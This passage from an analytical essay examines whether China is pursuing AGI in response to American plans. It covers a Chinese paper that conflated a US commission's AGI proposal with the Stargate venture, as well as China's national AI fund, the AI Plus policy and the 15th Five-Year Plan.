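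Their recommendations were fairly ordinary Chinese industrial policy. They wanted a larger share of the budget for basic AI research, tax breaks and subsidised loans for AI companies, and money to bring Chinese experts home from abroad. They also wanted more work on "East Data, West Computing", an existing project to process data from the crowded eastern provinces in the west. Their model for cooperation was Huawei's work on 5G with universities and suppliers. They did not propose a Chinese AGI programme, and their final list of recommendations does not mention AGI.

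### Two American plans in one

Li and Yang correctly say that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank would pay for data centres in the United States, but then describe the project as a government strategy with contracting powers, priority over other industries and rules for foreign investors. The comparison below sets their main claims beside the two American texts.

| Feature that Li and Yang credit to Stargate | The commission's proposals, November 2024 | Stargate's announcement, January 2025 |
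|---|---|---|
| Multiyear government contracts for AI companies | Yes, in the AGI recommendation | No |
| Priority equal to defence projects | Yes, through a "DX" rating | No |
| Limits on foreign investors' board seats | Yes, for investors based in China | No |
| AGI as the central goal | Yes | Partly: a critical step on the path to AGI |
| Hundreds of thousands of jobs | No | Yes |
| Money from Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank | No | Yes, and from MGX |
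| A framework for AI ethics | No | No |

The first two features are the specific requests that the USCC attached to its AGI proposal, and the limit on board seats is the fifth recommendation in the same list. Li and Yang say the limit would stop foreign investors from obtaining sensitive information through company boards, which matches the commission's warning that board seats give such investors "sensitive strategic information". OpenAI's announcement contains nothing like this. The venture is very unlikely to have adopted a general limit on foreign board members, since its chairman is Masayoshi Son of SoftBank.

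Li and Yang write that the Americans planned to simplify permits for data centres because energy infrastructure was a bottleneck in training large AI models. This also matches a suggestion made outside the commission's report, by commissioner Jacob Helberg, who gave the same reason to Anna Tong of Reuters when the report came out. Trump also promised to help Stargate get electricity, so this match alone would prove little.

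Together, the matches leave little doubt that Li and Yang merged an advisory proposal and a private venture into one state strategy. Their description of Stargate cites no sources, and the paper's 12 references include neither the commission's report nor the companies' announcement. They may have relied on Chinese summaries that had already confused the proposal with the venture.

They credit Stargate with several features that appear in neither American text: an ethics framework, a special body to audit its spending, and a first round of applications in health care, manufacturing, smart cities and finance. These look much more like features of a Chinese government plan than of an American data-centre venture. The Trump administration had repealed Biden's order on AI risks the day before Stargate's launch.

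Mistakes of this kind matter because each government bases its plans on what it thinks the other is doing. If the Pentagon could put OpenAI's chip orders ahead of everyone else's, Chinese officials would have good reason to see Stargate as a wartime mobilisation. A company that has to borrow money and find customers is much less alarming, and it can fail without any change in American policy.

The mistake also affects what China might copy. Li and Yang thought Stargate showed the value of concentrating national resources, but the venture depended on how much private money its partners could raise. A Chinese planner trying to match it would have to think about investors and cloud-computing customers before government contracts.

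Helberg had said, without publishing good evidence, that China was racing towards AGI. If Beijing had started a crash programme to match the powers that Li and Yang described, it would have given him that evidence and could have confirmed American fears as well. Each country would then have been responding to a programme that the other had not yet begun. Li and Yang's paper probably did little harm, because its recommendations would have suited almost any version of Stargate.

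### A fund and a bank

The closest thing to a Chinese Stargate in January 2025 was a national AI investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. The fund came before Stargate, though the close timing makes it easy to mistake for a reply. The authorities approved it on 17 January, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*, and Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported it on 20 January, the day before the Stargate announcement at the White House.

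The AI fund came two months after the commission published its AGI proposal, so it could have been a reply. But Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported that the full 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of China's state chip fund, known as the Big Fund. That would leave only about 60 million yuan for the Shanghai firm that manages the AI fund to contribute. The finance ministry, state banks and other investors had set up that phase of the Big Fund in May 2024, before the proposal, with 344 billion yuan. Fortune (2024) suggested at the time that American efforts to hold back China's chip industry might be one reason for its size.

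The Global Times report on the AI fund mentioned only one American policy, the previous week's chip rule, and did not say that the rule had caused the fund. After the Stargate announcement, the Global Times cited the fund in its article on the American venture as an example of China's "top-down effort" to develop AI faster, but it did not call either project an answer to the other.

Chinese officials also did not say that the fund was for AGI. Zhang Jianhua, an official at the industry ministry, said it would support early-stage projects, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, reported that the money was for AI infrastructure and advanced technology. Both descriptions could cover investment in AGI research or in a maker of factory robots.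 The fund is about one-sixtieth the size of the investment that Stargate's partners said they intended to make.

In the days after the Stargate announcement, news spread that the state-owned Bank of China would provide 1 trillion yuan (about $137.5 billion) over five years to support AI companies. ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* summarised the bank's statement, which covered finance for computing centres, property insurance and help raising money on capital markets.

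Some foreign readers made Li and Yang's mistake in reverse. The hardware news site TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) presented the bank's plan as a Chinese rival to Stargate and called it "an entirely state-sponsored initiative" that would supply AI companies with chips. It cited only a post on X. The state does own the bank, but a bank mostly provides credit, which its customers have to repay, so the plan was not a government budget for building AI.

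Bank of China also makes such pledges for other industries. In May 2026 it promised at least 1 trillion yuan for biomedicine over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). A pledge of this size therefore looks like the bank's usual way of backing an industry that Beijing favours. The AI plan became news just after Stargate, but the bank is unlikely to have designed a five-year financing plan in a few days. It may have chosen that week to publicise a plan it had already prepared. ForkLog's summary of the bank's statement mentions neither Stargate nor AGI.

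### AI Plus

In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang launched "AI Plus", a policy of putting AI into as many parts of the economy and public life as possible. This was eight months before the commission's report and 16 months before the White House published its AI Action Plan, so the policy did not begin as a response to either. China's State Council issued detailed instructions for AI Plus in late August 2025, a month after the American plan.

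The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It encourages companies to build their operations around AI from the start and to sell models and AI agents as services. Officials measure success largely by use. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year plan for one of China's largest cities, sets a 2030 target of a usage rate above 90 percent for new AI devices, agents and similar products. The target would be an odd measure of progress towards AGI, because a city could reach it with chatbots and smart cameras.

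In January 2026, eight government departments issued a more specific plan for manufacturing. It called for a secure supply of key AI technologies by 2027 and for the use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). The concern about supply can be traced to American export controls.

The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless treats AI Plus as an AGI policy, arguing that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernising the country. But none of the passages it quotes from the policy uses the Chinese term for AGI. They refer to agents, smart devices and models for scientific research, which companies can sell without coming close to AGI. Jamestown's claim that the policy supports advanced research as well as wide use is stronger, since scientific models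 are one of the policy's goals.

Chinese writers describe the policy in more practical terms. A commentary in China Electronics News (2026), a trade paper, says the core of the policy is to start from applications and connect technical advances to the needs of industry. The writer concedes that China is still catching up in some technologies and is short of computing power, but argues that global competition has moved from the performance of individual models to the strength of whole industries. This may be true, though it is also a convenient argument for China, which has many factories and too few chips.

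### AGI in the five-year plan

AGI entered national policy in March 2026, when the legislature adopted a plan for 2026–2030. The plan calls for innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and for the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to the translation of the draft in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

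The plan came after all three American moves, so on dates alone any of them could have influenced it. But it mentions AGI only briefly. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The author thinks the planners probably don't understand what AGI would mean. They may instead have understood it and thought it too distant to plan for.

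Specialists disagree on whether the plan means AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, since the Chinese term can mean either. Johanna Costigan prefers the broader translation in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan's next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose models and treats them as a separate subject. Qian's reading seems more likely, since Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose models and the planners had little reason to "explore" a path to them.

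The Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the full outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, describes its purpose as setting out the state's strategic intentions and guiding the behaviour of companies and citizens. Even half a sentence on AGI therefore gives researchers official permission to work on it, though without a deadline or a budget. Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, left AGI out.

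The plan mentions AI in general 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan of 2021, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in the same collection. He considers it very similar to the American AI Action Plan, because both describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, call for faster development and use, and support open-source models. The Chinese text also uses martial language about storming "heavily fortified positions". The main difference he finds is that Beijing gives the state a larger role.

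Similarities between the Chinese and American plans do not show that one government copied the other. China's previous five-year plan predated ChatGPT, so mentions of AI were almost certain to rise sharply in the new one whatever Washington did. Chorzempa points to no passage that cites the American plan, but Chinese planning documents seldom name foreign programmes, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence against copying.

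The influence of export controls is much easier to see. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that the controls pushed planners to get more work out of the chips they already had. The plan calls for a national network that sends computing jobs to underused data centres, and for central control over where local governments build new ones. It also encourages companies to move to large cloud providers. Schaefer cites an estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. The plan puts more emphasis on reducing waste, and less on building, than a copy of Stargate would have.

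The plan does include some very large projects. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that it explores building "ultra-large" computing clusters and has the government buy computing services. The clusters could train advanced models as well as run applications. But according to Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor, the state influences companies by changing what is profitable, not by telling them which models to build. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in public purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

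Foreign and Chinese observers read the plan very differently. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted its promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other fields. Two weeks later, Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies were doing so well. Both readings have some basis in the text, which is ambitious about technology in general but cautious about AGI.

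### A quiet race or a different goal?

The Jamestown Foundation argues that China is quietly racing to develop AGI while also promoting practical uses of AI. In its view, widespread use funds advanced research and wins it political support, and foreigners are wrong to assume that a government interested in practical uses must be indifferent to AGI. The foundation also traces official interest in AGI to well before the American plans. The city of Beijing helped found Zhu Songchun's AGI institute in 2020, and in May 2023 it promised computing power, training data and research money for "new paths" to AGI.

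These policies are the best evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI. Because they predate the American plans, they also count against the idea that those plans caused the interest. Jamestown also cites some weaker examples, including AGI competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui in late 2023. Both were for "innovation application" and offered help to commercial projects, so local officials may have used a fashionable term to attract companies.

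The Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025 is more likely to have been a response to Stargate, because it took place three months after Stargate was announced. At the session, Xi Jinping called for progress in basic theory and for hardware and software that China controls. But DeepSeek's success in January was at least as good a reason to hold the session, and the Politburo had held a similar one in 2018.

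Other analysts think China has a different goal. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a shared race to AGI powerful but misleading, and says Beijing prioritizes long-term development. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* identifies the main aims as self-reliance and the spread of AI through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, though it makes exceptions for the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, who talk about AGI.

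The spending figures mostly support the view that China has not launched a crash programme. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year. China's national AI fund holds little more than 1 percent of that. This comparison leaves out Chinese support through bank loans, local subsidies and public purchasing, but those channels spread the money over thousands of companies, whereas a crash programme would concentrate it on a few.

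Qian's account explains the evidence better than either reading alone. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but have not organised their policy around it. The pressure to pursue AGI comes mainly from scientists and companies that want to build it. They present their work as part of AI Plus because that is what the government wants to fund.

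Leading Chinese researchers also put more emphasis on machines that learn by acting in the physical world, while American laboratories increasingly expect AI that writes code and does research to produce its own successors. In the Chinese approach, a model takes in images and sound as well as text, predicts what will happen if it acts, acts through a robot body, and learns from the result. Progress would be slower, but China's factories and robot makers would be an advantage and its shortage of chips would matter less. Qian suspects that the shortage is partly why the approach is popular.

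This makes official language a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories are doing. Qian gives two examples of work that resembles the American route, though neither developer described it as a step towards self-improving AI. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that learned from its own use of tools and found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

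A secret government AGI programme is also possible, as it is in any country, but the published policies do not appear to be part of one. They set deadlines for using AI and for making chips and software in China, but none for AGI. No agency has the job of building it. Chinese companies and state-backed laboratories may still build AGI without a Manhattan Project, much as OpenAI hopes to.
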